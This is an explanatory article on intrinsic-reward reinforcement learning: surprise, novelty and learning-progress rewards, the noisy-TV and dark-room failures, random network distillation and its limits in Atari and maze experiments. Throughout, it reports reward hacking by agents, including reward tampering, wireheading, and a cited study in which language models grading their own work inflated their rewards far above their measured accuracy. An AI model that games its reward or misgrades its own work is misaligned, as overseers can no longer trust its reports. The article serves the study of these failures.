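# Agents driven by surprise and novelty, and how their rewards go wrong

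## Rewards made of surprise, novelty and prediction error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that usually measures success at a task, such as points in a game or parts that a robot arm has placed correctly. Since at least 1991, researchers have also built agents that earn reward for failing to predict what they see next, for reaching a place they have not been before, or for learning. Neuroscientists and psychologists use the same quantities to describe curiosity and disappointment in people and animals. One influential theory of the brain, by contrast, holds that living things act to keep surprise low. An agent can maximise each of these rewards through some behaviour that nobody wanted. It may spend its time watching random noise if it is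 rewarded for surprise, or hide in an empty room if it is rewarded for avoiding surprise.

### States, actions and rare rewards

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard account in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. Its aim is the largest total reward over time, which may mean passing up a reward now for the sake of more later. Where the interaction has no natural end, designers multiply a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there on:

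V(s) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), starting from state s

Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the discount factor, γ, with a corridor of three squares and a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end into the goal. If γ is 0, only the square next to the goal has any value, so an agent farther back has no basis for choosing a direction. If γ is 1, an agent in the middle square has no reason to walk towards the goal rather than away from it, since it can turn round and collect the same reward later. If γ is 0.9, the squares are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81, starting with the one nearest the goal, and the agent takes the shortest path.

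Random wandering will find the goal in a corridor that short. In a large maze it may never find it, and until it does every action looks equally worthless. Researchers call this the problem of sparse reward. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the further example of a robot arm that must complete a long sequence of movements before it earns anything. The usual remedy is to add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own predictions or memory, to the task reward that comes from the environment:

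total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The number β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. Designers hope that an agent looking for what it does not know will eventually come across what they want. They could instead reward subgoals, but Sutton and Barto warn against this because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. A reward for surprise or novelty avoids naming a subgoal, but it is still a stand-in for the real goal, and an agent can similarly earn it without achieving that goal.

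### Five quantities

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 definitions of surprise and sorts them by what they measure. Some measure how wrong a prediction was, and others measure how much the observer's beliefs had to change. Five quantities, not all of them kinds of surprise, matter most in choosing what to reward.

The simplest is surprisal. If the agent's model gave probability p to what it then observed,

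surprisal = −log₂ p

Surprisal measures how little the agent expected what happened. An event that was certain has a surprisal of 0 bits, an event with a one-in-two chance has 1 bit, and an event with a one-in-eight chance has 3 bits. The average surprisal of a random source equals its entropy when the observer already knows the source's probabilities.

Novelty is a matter of how rarely the agent has met a state before. With n for the number of visits, a common bonus is

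novelty bonus = 1/√n

so a fourth visit pays half as much as a first. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, mention 1/n as another choice, and point out a difficulty with both: when states are something like camera images, the agent will see most of them at most once. Programs then have to estimate how familiar a state is from its likeness to earlier ones.

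Information gain, also called Bayesian surprise, measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. For an agent that spreads its belief over a set of hypotheses h about the world,

information gain = sum over h of p_after(h) × log₂( p_after(h) / p_before(h) )

An event can be very improbable and still produce no Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an observer's beliefs change. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, adapt an example in which an observer has only two models of the world and both gave the event a low probability. If the two probabilities were equal, the event startles the observer but doesn't change its beliefs about which model is right.

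Learning progress is the fall in prediction error that learning brings about. In one common version the agent goes back to the observation it has just learned from and asks how much better it would now predict it:

learning progress = log₂ p_after(observation) − log₂ p_before(observation)

Learning progress is more practical to use as a reward than information gain because it requires only the same model before and after an update. Information gain requires the agent to track every hypothesis about its world, which is rarely feasible.

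The last of the five, reward prediction error, concerns how good the outcome was and ignores what the outcome looked like. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives the usual formula, with s for the old state and s′ for the new one:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the agent's estimate of value. The error is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected, negative when they turn out worse, and zero when a reward arrives exactly as expected, however large it is.

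### Surprise without novelty, and novelty without surprise

People often use "novelty" and "surprise" interchangeably, including in scientific papers. Barto and colleagues argue that the words name different operations, since detecting novelty requires comparing an experience with memory, while detecting surprise requires comparing it with a prediction. After a thousand tosses of a fair coin, heads has a visit count in the hundreds and earns almost no novelty bonus, yet each toss still carries one full bit of surprisal. Barto and colleagues give an everyday example of surprise without novelty, in which a driver finds the car door locked after pressing what seemed to be the unlock button.

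Novelty can also occur without surprise. Suppose an agent has been through eleven identical rooms along a corridor and now opens the door of the twelfth. The novelty bonus is at its maximum because the agent has never been there, but surprisal is close to zero because its model predicted everything in the room, including the furniture. Barto and colleagues would call such cases unusual. They write that surprise often, and perhaps always, accompanies novelty, because an observer who is always predicting something cannot have predicted a thing it has no way to represent. This argument does not apply to the twelfth room only because the room is a new place with entirely familiar features.

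The distinction between surprise and novelty also shows up in human behaviour. In *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), Xu and colleagues fitted a model with separate terms for surprise, novelty and reward to people's choices in a multi-step task. Participants explored to find novelty, while surprise changed how fast they revised what they had learned. If that is right, a designer who rewards an agent for surprise to imitate human curiosity may have chosen the wrong quantity.

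### A lamp, a coin and a dial

A numerical example shows the differences. An agent can look at a lamp that is always on, toss a coin that it knows to be fair, or read a dial that is stuck at one of eight digits. Before it reads the dial, the agent considers all eight digits equally likely. Moving between the three takes no time.

| Reward | Lamp | Coin | Dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal, first visit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits |
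| Surprisal, each later visit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information gain, first visit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Information gain, each later visit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Novelty bonus, first visit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Novelty bonus, hundredth visit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An agent whose reward is surprisal reads the dial once and then tosses the coin forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, endless tossing gives a total reward of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 bits, and reading the dial first raises the total to 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 bits. Information gain rewards only that first look at the dial. Learning progress gives the same rewards here, because the agent's probability for the digit rises from 1/8 to 1, an improvement of 3 bits, while its probability for heads stays at one half however often it tosses the coin.

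A theorem by Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, accounts for the pattern. For an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability,

average surprisal = average information gain + entropy that would remain if the agent knew how its world works

The sum is 3 + 0 at the dial, 0 + 1 at the coin and 0 + 0 at the lamp. The information gain comes from reducible (epistemic) uncertainty, which more data would remove. The remaining entropy is irreducible (aleatoric). Surprisal is the sum of the two, so a surprisal reward weights them equally.

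Most observations mix learnable information with noise. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with even odds. The agent gives heads a probability of 3/4, and the first toss has an average surprisal of 0.81 bits, of which 0.31 is information about which coin it is and 0.5 is noise. Once a tail comes up, the agent knows the coin is fair and has nothing left to learn, but the surprisal rises to 1 bit per toss.

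Burda and colleagues list two further causes of prediction error, which the theorem assumes away but which occur in real programs: a model too limited for what it has to predict, and a training process that fails to find the best fit. If the model cannot represent the rule behind a perfectly regular sequence, that sequence can keep surprising the agent just as the coin does.

The novelty bonus doesn't depend on any of this. A hundred visits to any one of the three places earn about 19 in total, while a hundred visits spread evenly earn about 30, so the agent keeps moving among the lamp, coin and dial. It doesn't get stuck, but it also doesn't favor the one place where it could learn something. Whether it gets stuck also depends on what the program counts as a state. If the coin were a screen of static and each frame counted as a separate state, every frame would be a first visit and the bonus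 would never fade.

### Three ways to go wrong

The agent tossing the coin is *seeking noise*. This failure is usually called the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about a television showing static. Researchers later put such a television in a maze for a real agent to find. The agent's model of the coin is perfect, and tossing the coin is the best available way to collect the reward the designer specified.

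If the sign is reversed, the agent receives a penalty equal to surprisal. The penalty is 1 bit for each toss of the coin, 3 bits for the first reading of the dial only, and zero for the lamp. The agent stares at the lamp and never reads the dial, although the dial would be just as predictable after a single reading. This is *avoiding stimulation*, the core of the dark-room objection to the free-energy principle, the theory that brains work to keep surprise low.

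The third failure, *manufacturing unpredictability*, becomes possible once the agent can act on the sources as well as choose among them. Suppose the agent has a lever that spins the dial to a new random digit. Pulling the lever takes one step and earns nothing, and reading the dial on the next step earns 3 bits, so the agent averages 1.5 bits a step, compared with 1 from the coin. An agent rewarded for surprisal therefore leaves the coin for the lever. An agent rewarded for information gain may do the same, because each spin destroys what it knew about the dial and gives it something new to learn. The dial used to yield 3 bits only once, but now it yields them after every spin. Elmoznino and colleagues rule this out by assumption, since they measure information about features of the world that stay fixed for a whole episode. A designer who wants the same protection has to decide in advance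 which facts the agent should be rewarded for learning.

### Reward hacking and tampering

All three failures are cases of reward hacking, in which an agent obtains high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It compares a proxy reward, which the agent optimises, with the true reward, which the designer cares about, and calls the proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy total can never lower the expected true total. When the agent can adopt any policy, including randomised ones, a pair of reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. The proof assumes that total reward grows in proportion to the number of visits to each state and action. This does not hold for a bonus that fades, so the proof does not strictly cover most intrinsic rewards. The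 result still suggests that sounding harmless is little reason to expect a proxy to be safe.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists reward gaming, specification gaming, reward overoptimization and reward tampering as synonyms or closely related terms, but reward tampering is worth distinguishing from the others. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use the term only for an agent that improperly influences the process that produces its reward. They divide it into tampering with the inputs, so that the reward function receives false information about the world, and tampering with the reward function itself. An agent that tosses a real coin all day does neither. If it fed random numbers into its own camera, it would be tampering with its inputs, and if it overwrote the stored value of its reward,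 it would be tampering with the reward.

Wireheading is the older word for this second group of behaviours. It goes back to experiments in 1954 in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through electrodes and, according to Everitt and colleagues, forgot to eat and sleep. Some writers use the term only for direct interference with the reward signal, as in the forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology*. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, apply it to any manipulation of the measurement and treat it as a subset of reward hacking. They trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. Incentives explain only part of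 that gap, because grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when the grades had no effect on the reward, compared with 0.92 when they did.

Intrinsic rewards make it harder to tell hacking from tampering. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because it "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". Surprisal, however, depends on the agent's own model, which the agent changes whenever it learns. An agent that could make itself learn badly or forget would keep being surprised by the dial without altering the camera, the dial or the reward.

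One remedy is to make rewards fade as the agent comes to expect them, which psychologists call habituation. The dial in the table already stops giving reward once the agent knows the digit. The coin would stop too, on average, if the expected 1 bit were subtracted from the reward for each toss. Gershman proposes an agent that pursues better-than-expected reward, so a goal stops attracting it once it has learned to reach that goal. Gershman also argues that such an agent would find it hard to deceive itself, because if it made everything rewarding, its expectations would rise to match. But an agent whose every reward fades always has a reason to seek or create new rewards, or to keep its expectations low. It is unclear whether habituation is a cure or whether it turns an agent that sits in front of noise into one that has to keep producing more.

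## Curious game players: a television in a maze and skulls in Montezuma's Revenge

In 2018 researchers at OpenAI, Berkeley and Edinburgh gave a surprisal reward to agents that learned from raw images, and ran them in dozens of video games and simulated worlds. Most of the agents did better than expected. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reported those results in August, along with an experiment in which a television distracted an agent from its goal. Two months later some of the same researchers published random network distillation (RND), a novelty bonus meant to avoid the noisy-TV problem. Later tests have found limits to both the successes and the remedy.

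### Playing without a score

Each agent in the large-scale study had a forward model, a neural network that takes the current screen and the agent's action and predicts the next screen. The reward was the surprisal of what then appeared. Burda and colleagues assumed that the model's predictions have a bell-shaped spread of fixed width. Under that assumption surprisal is, apart from constants, the squared distance between prediction and outcome:

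reward = ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The features are a list of numbers that another network computes from the screen. Predicting pixels worked badly in every environment, perhaps because small, irrelevant details made up most of the error. Two other kinds of features worked better. Random features came from a network whose random weights never changed. Inverse-dynamics features came from a network that learned to infer the agent's action from two successive screens. This training encourages the network to keep information about whatever the agent can affect and drop the rest.

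The 54 environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a juggling task, an ant-like robot, a game of Pong in which curious agents controlled both paddles, and two versions of a maze. For the main experiments, the researchers withheld both the game score and the signal that a game had ended from training. They withheld the signal because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent that earns one point for every step it stays alive will score well. Without the signal, losing the last life just took the agent back to the opening screen. The agent could predict that part of the game well, so returning there earned it little reward, and it learned to avoid dying.

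The agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features. Random play is a low bar, but some agents did far better. In Mario, an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The Pong agents kept their rallies going for so long that the Atari emulator broke down.

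Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents do well in games partly because of how people design them. In a well-made game, a player who makes progress keeps seeing new things, so an agent looking for what it can't predict tends to make progress too. In Breakout, for instance, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated the longer the ball stays in play. If they are right, the results may not carry over to other environments. Even in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random play.

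An agent could also score well for reasons that had little to do with the game. OpenAI's blog post about this work, *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, describes a bowling agent that played better than agents trained on the score. The researchers think it was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes in a hard-to-predict way after a strike. In Pong, an agent facing the game's built-in opponent tried to prolong the match rather than win it.

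### What a perfect model still earns

One might expect the reward to dry up as the forward model improves. In a world with any randomness it doesn't. Write p(x) for the true probability that observation x comes next, and q(x) for the probability that the agent's model gives it. The average reward for the transition is then

sum over x of p(x) × log₂(1/q(x)) = H + D

H = sum over x of p(x) × log₂(1/p(x))

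D = sum over x of p(x) × log₂(p(x)/q(x))

H is the entropy of the transition. D measures how far the model is from the truth, and it is never negative and is zero only when the model has every probability right. Learning can reduce D to zero but does not change H, so an agent with a perfect model still earns the entropy of each transition as reward and will seek the transitions with the highest entropy. Unlike Elmoznino and colleagues' theorem, this identity holds for any model, however the agent obtained it.

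If a television's remote control picks one of eight channels at random, with equal probability, each press has an entropy of 3 bits. An agent that starts with a slightly wrong model, giving one channel a probability of 0.3 and each of the others 0.1, earns an average reward of 3.12 bits per press. Once it has learned the true probabilities, it earns 3 bits, so learning all it can about the television reduces its reward by about 4%.

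The agents in the study earned squared error, for which a similar identity holds:

average of ‖guess − outcome‖² = ‖guess − average outcome‖² + variance of the outcome

The model's best guess is the average of the eight pictures, a blur that the television never shows, so the agent receives the variance as its reward every time. Entropy and variance can rank sources of noise differently. A coin toss that changes one pixel and a coin toss that turns the whole screen from black to white both have 1 bit of entropy, but the second produces a far larger squared error in the pixels. An agent rewarded for squared error therefore prefers randomness that changes a lot of what it sees.

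Prediction error can also stay high in an environment that isn't random, if the agent's model is inadequate. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes a three-dimensional maze in which the agent carries a laser-like gadget that is useless for the task. An agent rewarded for prediction error kept tagging the walls with the gadget instead of looking for the goal. The result of each shot was predictable in principle, but apparently the agent couldn't learn enough physics to predict it.

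### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues hadn't seen agents get stuck on noise in the Atari games, so they built an environment where it could happen. They started from a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent began in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees to the left or right, or do nothing. The only task reward was 1 for reaching the goal. An agent with only this reward never found the goal. With the curiosity reward added, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

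They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-dynamics features. Inverse-dynamics features probably help little here because the network that produces them has to recognise the agent's actions, and a change of channel is good evidence that the agent took that action. In principle, they should still filter out some kinds of noise, since they concentrate on what the agent controls.

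When the researchers ran the experiment for long enough, some agents began to reach the goal consistently despite the television. Savinov and Lillicrap discuss the same set-up as a thought experiment, and they expect a surprise-driven agent to end up in front of the television forever.

A likely reason for the milder result is that these agents also had a task reward. Suppose that a practised agent needs 100 steps to reach the goal and then starts again, earning an average of 0.01 per step. The television gives it more reward only if the bonus for each press, multiplied by β, is above 0.01. Until it first finds the goal, the agent can only choose between the television and whatever else in the maze is still surprising. If this is right, noise does the most harm early, by delaying the first success, and whether the agent later leaves the television alone depends on the designer's choice of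 β.

Researchers still build tests on this pattern. The benchmarks in *CIG* (2026) replace part of the agent's view with random content that refreshes only when the agent takes a particular action. The agent controls when the content changes but not what appears.

### Random network distillation

RND keeps prediction error as the reward but changes what the agent has to predict. It uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The predictor network sees the same screen and learns to reproduce those numbers, training only on screens that the agent has visited. The reward is the remaining error:

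reward = ‖predictor(screen) − target(screen)‖²

The predictor learns to reproduce the target's meaningless numbers for screens like those it has trained on, but reproduces them poorly for unfamiliar ones, so its error can stand in for a visit count. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and one other digit in varying proportions, then measured the error on new images of the other digit. The error was smaller when the predictor had trained on more examples of that digit.

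The RND paper distinguishes four sources of prediction error. Only the first is what a designer wants to reward.

| Source of error | Predicting the next screen | RND |
|---|---|---|
| Too few similar examples | Present | Present, and intended |
| An answer that is partly random | Present | Absent, because the target gives one answer per screen |
| Missing information, or a model too limited for the task | Present | Absent, because both networks see the same screen and the predictor can represent the target |
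| Training that fails to find the best fit | Present | Present |

Randomness and an inadequate model cause the noisy-TV problem, and RND should be free of both. OpenAI concluded in its blog post that the method's design choices "make RND immune to the noisy-TV problem".

Burda and colleagues considered the objection that a predictor could learn to copy the target perfectly, which would remove the reward even for screens the agent had never seen. They took the digit experiment as evidence that ordinary training doesn't generalise that well. Later work found that it sometimes does. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, trained RND on points arranged in a ring and found that its error was also low in the empty middle, far from any training example. An agent with such a bonus would treat an unexplored area as familiar.

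Jeong and colleagues trace the problem to the two networks' matching architectures. Designers usually give the predictor the same architecture as the target so that it can represent the target, but this also makes it likely to guess the target's output correctly where it has no data. They replace the target network with random wave-like functions and let the designer choose how quickly these vary from one input to the next. In their experiments, this improved both the detection of unfamiliar inputs and the agents' performance.

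### Crossing and recrossing a room boundary

The main test of RND was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with 24 rooms in its first level. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) calls it perhaps the hardest Atari game in the collection. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy, climb another ladder and take a key. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a standard learning program that explored by occasionally acting at random still scored 0 after 200 million frames. Bellemare and colleagues' agent, which earned a bonus for rarely seen screens, explored 15 rooms and scored 6,600 at best.

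An agent with the RND bonus and no task reward consistently found more than half of the rooms. For the main comparison, Burda and colleagues combined the bonus with the game score and had the agent estimate the future value of each separately. The estimate for the bonus included future games, but the estimate for the score covered only the current game. If the score estimate had also included future games, the agent could have exploited it by collecting a reward near the start, deliberately ending the game, and repeating this endlessly.

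They also built a comparison agent that differed only in its prediction problem. It had to predict the random features of the next screen from the current screen and its own action, as in the large-scale study. The table gives average final scores on six games with rare rewards.

| Game | No bonus | Next-screen error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
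| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rewarded for next-screen error did much worse than an agent with no bonus. Burda and colleagues found that at the end of training it was going back and forth between two rooms. The game has no television and is almost entirely deterministic, but the researchers had added randomness by following a common recommendation to use "sticky actions". At each step, with a probability of 0.25, the game ignored the agent's choice and repeated the agent's previous action. This prevents an agent from succeeding by memorising a fixed sequence of moves, but it also meant that an agent next to a room boundary could not predict whether its next step would take it across.

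Sticky actions make every step in the game slightly unpredictable, but the squared-error formula suggests why the agent settled at a boundary between rooms. If a step leads to one of two screens with probabilities p and 1 − p, and the squared distance between their features is d², even a perfect model has an average error of p(1 − p)d². With p at 0.25, this is about 0.19d² wherever the agent is, so the error depends on d. That distance is small in the middle of a room, where a repeated action moves the player's figure by a few pixels, and larger at a boundary, where it replaces the whole picture.

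This agent created unpredictability as well as seeking it, since the next room was uncertain only when the agent walked up to the boundary. Similar behaviour appeared in Private Eye and Pitfall!. According to OpenAI's blog post, the researchers had expected the noisy-TV problem to matter little in games like Montezuma's Revenge, because so little in them is random. But a small amount of randomness in the controls was enough to cause the problem once the agent could choose where to use it.

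The two agents differed only in their prediction problem, so the comparison isolates its effect well. It is weaker evidence that RND is a good way to explore in general. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) added RND, a prediction-error bonus and two older count-based bonuses to the same learning program. They trained each combination for 200 million frames, about a tenth of what most of the RND experiments had used. On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both count-based bonuses averaged close to 5,000 points and beat the baselines by a wide margin, but the prediction-error bonus did not.

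On six other games considered hard to explore, Taïga and colleagues found no visible advantage for any bonus over occasional random actions. Across the full set of 60 Atari games, the bonuses helped on a few and hurt on others by about as much. They suspect that the field had tuned its methods to a single game, and that part of the progress on that game came from better learning programs.

Even with RND, the agent only occasionally completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. The last two doors block the final room, so the player has to save two keys for them and give up the immediate reward for opening two easier doors. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make the agent try this, and it found the solution only by accident. They conclude that RND handles short-term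 choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not long-term plans. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) nevertheless counts RND as a strong exploration method, because the agent learns to predict how much novelty lies ahead as well as how much it has just found.

### Dancing with skulls

The RND agent didn't get stuck at room boundaries, but Burda and colleagues noticed that once it had obtained all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall! and called it "dancing with skulls".

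They tentatively suggest that dangerous situations, being hard to reach and survive, may be rare in the agent's past experience compared with safe ones, so the predictor has had little training on them. During one game, many of the bonus's peaks came when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or got past a difficult obstacle, which is consistent with this explanation. If rarity is the whole explanation, the habit should weaken as the predictor trains on more close calls. It could still last a long time if there are many different ways to be close to a skull and most attempts end quickly.

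The way the agent adds up its rewards may make it more likely to risk death. Once it has collected the points within reach, it loses little game score by dying, and its bonus total continues past the end of the game. The main drawback of dying is having to go back through familiar rooms.

Unlike watching television, surviving near a skull takes skill, so the situation is rare. Seeking it out is still reward hacking in the sense used here. Burda and colleagues wanted the bonus to lead the agent to new rooms and new points, but when the agent could no longer find those easily, it obtained the bonus by taking risks that served no purpose in the game.

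### How far the immunity goes

RND is argued to be immune because its target network always gives the same output for the same screen. Whether this helps depends on whether the noise repeats screens. With an eight-channel television, the predictor soon learns all eight pictures and the bonus fades, even though the order stays random. An agent rewarded for next-screen error would keep getting rewards from the same television indefinitely. If the television shows static, practically every frame is new to the predictor, so the bonus fades only if the predictor can generalise from old static to new.

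Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, tested RND in a maze of four rooms, one of them noisy. An extra coordinate in the agent's observation jumped to a random value between 0 and 11 at every step in the noisy room and stayed at 0 elsewhere. The RND agent's task reward, for reaching the goal in the corner opposite the start, had a weight of 2, and its novelty bonus had a weight of 1. They compared it with a goal-conditioned agent, which has no novelty bonus. That agent receives a description of a single goal and moves towards places that resemble the goal in its own learned representation.

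The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent, and this continued after it had found the goal. The researchers also divided the maze into cells and counted different values of the random coordinate as different cells, so the noise raised the number of cells from 121 to 371. RND visited 91% of them in 300,000 steps, while the goal-conditioned agent visited 36%. Without the noise, RND had covered slightly less of the maze than the goal-conditioned agent.

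These results contradict the claim of immunity, but they don't show the agent getting stuck. Adding noise to the maze lowered the RND agent's success rate by about 11% from 90%, and its rival's by about 8% from 98%. A second experiment also suggests that randomness was only part of the attraction. Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the noise with an extra dimension that the agent could move through freely but that was irrelevant to the goal. RND again explored more of the space, 65% against 40%. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching any unfamiliar place, relevant or not, and random values readily produce unfamiliar observations.

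Stronger noise can trap an RND agent almost completely. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a 30 by 30 grid whose cells each show a pattern of 200 on-or-off pixels. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern, so an agent can learn it. Cells in the right half show a new random pattern on every visit, and with 2²⁰⁰ possibilities, a pattern is unlikely to recur. The agent starts just on the noisy side and trains a model to predict the pattern in each cell. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured the model's error on the learnable half. A model that rated every pixel as equally likely to be on or off would have an error of about 7.07 there.

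| Reward | Error on the learnable half | Share of the last 5,000 steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND on the pattern | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |

The two RND agents were in the same grid and differed only in what their networks received as input. The agent that saw the patterns failed nearly as badly as the one rewarded for prediction error, and its model learned almost nothing. The other RND agent saw only its row and column, and it avoided this failure because there are just 900 positions and each becomes familiar after enough visits. Hou and colleagues also found that existing intrinsic rewards, including RND, performed worse in noisy environments.

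RND's resistance to noise therefore depends on the input at least as much as on the method. RND works as intended at room boundaries in Montezuma's Revenge, where the screens are familiar and only their order is uncertain. A designer who wants the same protection against static has to remove the static from the input, which requires knowing in advance which part of the observation is noise. Removing it also doesn't make the agent prefer places where it can learn. The agent that saw only its position spent barely more than half of its time in the learnable half of the grid, because an unvisited cell earns the same kind of bonus on either side of the border. To create that preference, the designer has to use a different reward, either for learning progress or for prediction error minus the part that is noise.

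## Rewarding what can be learned instead of what is unpredictable

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published designs for two curious controllers, programs that choose actions partly to improve their own model of the world. The controller in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* earned reward whenever its model made a mistake. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* explained why this goes wrong in a partly random world and proposed rewarding improvement in the model instead. Researchers were still refining this approach in 2026. Their versions resist noise much better than a reward for raw error, but they still have trouble telling slow progress from no progress.

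### Two controllers from 1991

Both controllers contain a world model, which does the same job as the forward model in the game-playing agents. In the notation of Bhaskara and Wang, the original controller's reward is

reward = e_before

where e_before is the distance between the model's prediction and what the agent then observed. Schmidhuber expected this reward to fade with practice. As the model learned to predict a situation, the controller would earn less there, get "bored" and move on. In a random part of the world, however, the boredom never comes. Schmidhuber also saw a related problem with things that are learnable but difficult, since a sensible learner would start with the easy ones.

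The repair is to reward learning progress, measured as the drop in error:

reward = e_before − e_after

Here e_after is the error on the same observation after the model has trained on it once. Suppose the model's error on some pattern starts at 8 and halves with each visit. The agent earns 4, then 2, then 1, and so on, for a total that approaches 8. Training cannot bring the average error on static below a certain level, so the reward there should fall to zero however large the errors are.

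That formula is a simplification. Schmidhuber's own system had an extra network, the confidence module, which learned how large an error to expect from the world model in each situation. The reward was the fall in that expected error after each update. If the confidence module is a simple table that moves a fraction η of the way towards each new error, this works out as

reward = η × (expected error − new error)

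A random source produces some new errors above the expected error and some below it, and these differences cancel over many visits. If the agent can learn to predict the source, new errors keep falling below the expected error until there is nothing left to learn.

Schmidhuber tested the system in a world of 100 states whose reactions to the agent were partly random and partly deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement, because it did not include the raw-error controller, a design that Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990.

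### Why noise can look like progress

The argument that improvement is zero on noise applies to the model's average error, but an agent only measures its error on individual outcomes. Suppose a model predicts a fair coin toss with a single number, where heads is 1 and tails is 0. Its best guess is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 on every toss. If the coin lands heads and training moves the guess a tenth of the way towards the outcome, to 0.55, the error on that same toss falls to 0.45 and the agent earns a reward of 0.05. It would have earned the same for tails. But the model's average squared error on future tosses has risen slightly, from 0.25 to 0.2525.

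Each update to a learner this simple removes a tenth of the error on the observation it has just seen. The one-step improvement is therefore always proportional to the raw error, and the agent would still watch the television. The fraction varies more in larger networks, but they also tend to fit whatever they saw last. The ideal reasoner in the earlier coin example avoids the problem because it already knows that the coin is fair and doesn't revise its beliefs after a toss.

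Checking the updated model on a fresh observation would remove this bias, but the two errors would then come from different random draws, and the difference between them could easily be larger than any real progress. Bhaskara and Wang describe the error after a single update as a high-variance estimate of the error that learning can't remove. They add that the estimate's accuracy depends on how much the model has been trained, so it is least reliable early on.

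Later designs replace a single measurement with an estimate that a network has learned from many observations. They differ in what the network estimates.

### Subtracting the expected variance

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, built "aleatoric mapping agents" (AMAs), which estimate how noisy each situation is. For every pixel of the next screen, the agent's network produces a best guess and a variance, meaning the squared error it expects that guess to have on average. It trains to minimise

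loss = squared error / variance + λ × log(variance)

A high variance makes errors cost less in the first term but adds to the second. With λ at 1, the loss is lowest when the variance matches the average squared error. The reward is

reward = squared error − w × variance

When w is 1, the agent's average reward from static is zero once the network has learned how variable the static is. A new but orderly place should still earn a reward, because the error there is high and the network hasn't learned to predict that error.

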